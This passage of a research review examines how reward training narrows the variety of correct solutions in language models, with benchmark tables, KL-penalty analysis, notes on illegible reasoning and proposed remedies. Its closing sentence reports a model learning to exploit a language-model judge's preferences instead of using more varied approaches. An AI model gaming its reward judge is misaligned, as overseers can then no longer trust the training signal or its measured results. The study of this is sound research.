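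Current commercial models also show little variety on this test. Seven of them answered 99.1% of the questions on the first three difficulty levels correctly, with an average diversity of 0.232. A small open model answered 27.3% of its questions correctly but had a diversity of 0.570. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts on the third level, and 95.1% of pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different ones. The test did not compare these models before and after reward training, so the figures do not show how much of the narrowing came from that training.

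The benchmark counts Python programs that return the same output as one solution, even if their code differs. In ordinary mathematics, solutions differ more in their method than in their result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, therefore asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. An algebraic proof and a geometric one counted as different, while two versions of the same algebra did not. The 17 annotators, who labelled each pair twice, agreed on 80% of 80 pairs.

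Standard diversity scores often disagreed with the human labels. Small changes in wording could make two versions of one approach look more different than two separate approaches. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to sort solutions by approach, and it matched the human labels 85% of the time.

They used this judge to test ordinary GRPO and three methods meant to preserve diversity. DQO rewards differences between vector representations of the answers, DIVER-TD rewards differences in wording, and DIVER-ED rewards the use of different equations. The last two columns show the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem.

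| Training | 3B pass@1 | 3B pass@32 | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@32 | 3B approaches | 7B approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.19 | 60.30 | 19.10 | 66.52 | 2.302 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.81 | 64.44 | 37.08 | 71.70 | 1.786 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.48 | 63.85 | 31.86 | 66.20 | 1.853 | 1.508 |
| DIVER-TD | 28.22 | 65.93 | 38.36 | 72.19 | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| DIVER-ED | 29.31 | 66.67 | 39.42 | 71.11 | 1.884 | 1.573 |

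GRPO raised pass@32 at both model sizes while reducing the number of approaches, so pass@k can improve as the variety of correct reasoning falls. Two of the three diversity methods preserved slightly more approaches than GRPO in the smaller model, but all three preserved fewer in the larger one.

### Why equal rewards leave rare solutions rare

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains why a KL penalty does not spread probability evenly over correct answers. Answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, which follows from the formula in the first section.

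Suppose one correct answer starts with a probability of 0.10 and another with 0.001. All other answers are wrong and have a reward of 0.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.232 | 0.0023 | 0.766 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1, with corrected reward | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 |

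At β = 0.1, the rare answer becomes ten times as common as before but still makes up only 1% of correct answers. No choice of β changes the 100-to-1 ratio of common to rare correct answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer keeps some probability. That is true, but here a user would need about 70 samples for an even chance of seeing the rare answer.

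GX-Chen and colleagues correct this imbalance by changing the reward, a method they call MARA. In the example, the formula gives a correction of β ln(0.10/0.001), or 0.46 at β = 0.1. Adding this to the rare answer's reward exactly cancels its disadvantage, as the last row shows. They report that MARA improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. It also worked with the KL divergence taken in either direction, while the ordinary reward failed with both.

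*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes collapse to the usual direction of the divergence, from the policy to its target. If both directions fail under the ordinary reward, as in the previous result, changing the direction is not enough on its own.

The formula still does not account for everything that ModeBench measured. If correct answers kept their proportions, diversity among them would stay the same, but it fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer an explanation. An ideal update preserves these proportions, but real updates use small samples. Under certain assumptions, the resulting noise lowers expected entropy over time, even if every answer gets the same reward. (The constant-reward experiments in translation showed the same tendency.)

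Models may also lose variety because they cannot learn the ideal policy, which is the base model with all wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a weak KL penalty favours narrow policies in that case. Suppose a varied policy is correct 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model, while a narrow one is correct 99% of the time and has a divergence of 3. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.90 and the narrow one 0.69. When β is 0.01, the narrow policy scores higher, at 0.96 against 0.945. The stronger penalty therefore preserves variety in this example but lowers accuracy from 99% to 95%.

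The three accounts are compatible. Equal rewards explain why training does not make rare solutions common, while noise and limited networks explain why those solutions can become even rarer.

### Reasoning that is hard to read

Checking only the final answer does not require the reasoning to be readable. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. According to the company's 2025 report, the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

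Performance may have been lower because mixing languages helped the model reason, or because adding a second training objective can lower performance on the first. Either way, the mixed text did not indicate an error in checking the answers, because the reward did not measure readability.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Many produced reasoning that was hard for people or other models to follow, then gave a readable final answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose allowed only the legible parts of the reasoning, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that some of the illegible text was useful to the model. However, among repeated answers to the same question, legibility was not related to correctness.

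Such text complicates efforts to increase diversity. The reference model assigns low probability both to garbled correct solutions and to unusual but well-written ones. A method that raises the reward for rare correct answers could therefore favour both, unless it also checks readability.

### Which remedies preserve correct alternatives

Many remedies aim to keep entropy high. Cui and colleagues proposed two that act on the small group of tokens most responsible for its fall, which are both likely and strongly reinforced. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe*, documentation for an open-source training library, the methods improved accuracy over GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These figures do not measure variety among correct solutions.

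*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several remedies for entropy loss on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no consistent link between entropy and results. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems at the larger size. DAPO, which loosens the upper limit on updates, solved the most at that size, 77.2%. But its pass@64 was 92.6%, lower than KL-Cov's 94.0% and the 94.8% of another method, EP-GRPO.

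Clip-Cov failed badly in the larger model. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, while answers grew to the maximum length and the model almost stopped marking its final answer. By then, most groups contained only wrong answers, so the model had little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reward training, recommends Clip-Cov but also describes a run in which answers became drastically shorter despite its use. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful learning.

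A KL penalty on the whole answer does not reliably protect diversity either. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 barely changed but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* instead gives a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely tried. In one version, the bonus is the inverse square root of the number of times the answer has appeared, minus a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers that have appeared fewer than four times and negative for those that have appeared more than four times. Another version penalises repeated answers within a group. Both generally improved pass@k for up to 32 attempts. But most mathematics problems have one correct final answer, so although the bonus may help a model search for that answer, it doesn't reward reaching it in a second way.

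Re:Max, a replay method by d'Aliberti and colleagues, provides direct evidence of more varied correct solutions. The first time the model finds a new correct solution, the trainer stores one example of it. The model then regularly practises all the stored solutions to a problem equally often. If a solution makes up 1% of the model's answers, a group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing it. Once it is one of two stored solutions, it gets half of the practice for that problem.

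Replay raised accuracy and the diversity of correct solutions in models of three sizes and on all five types of problem. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, the replay methods also beat eight other training methods on both measures, averaged over the five types. Huang and colleagues instead propose penalising only changes in the proportions of correct answers, so that training can still eliminate wrong ones. They report that this penalty preserved variety while limiting the reward less than an ordinary KL penalty did.

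Replay depends on a program that can tell one solution from another, which is possible for graph colourings but difficult for mathematical reasoning. Lee and colleagues tried to address this difficulty by rewarding a model when a language-model judge found different approaches in its solutions. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of using a wider range of approaches.
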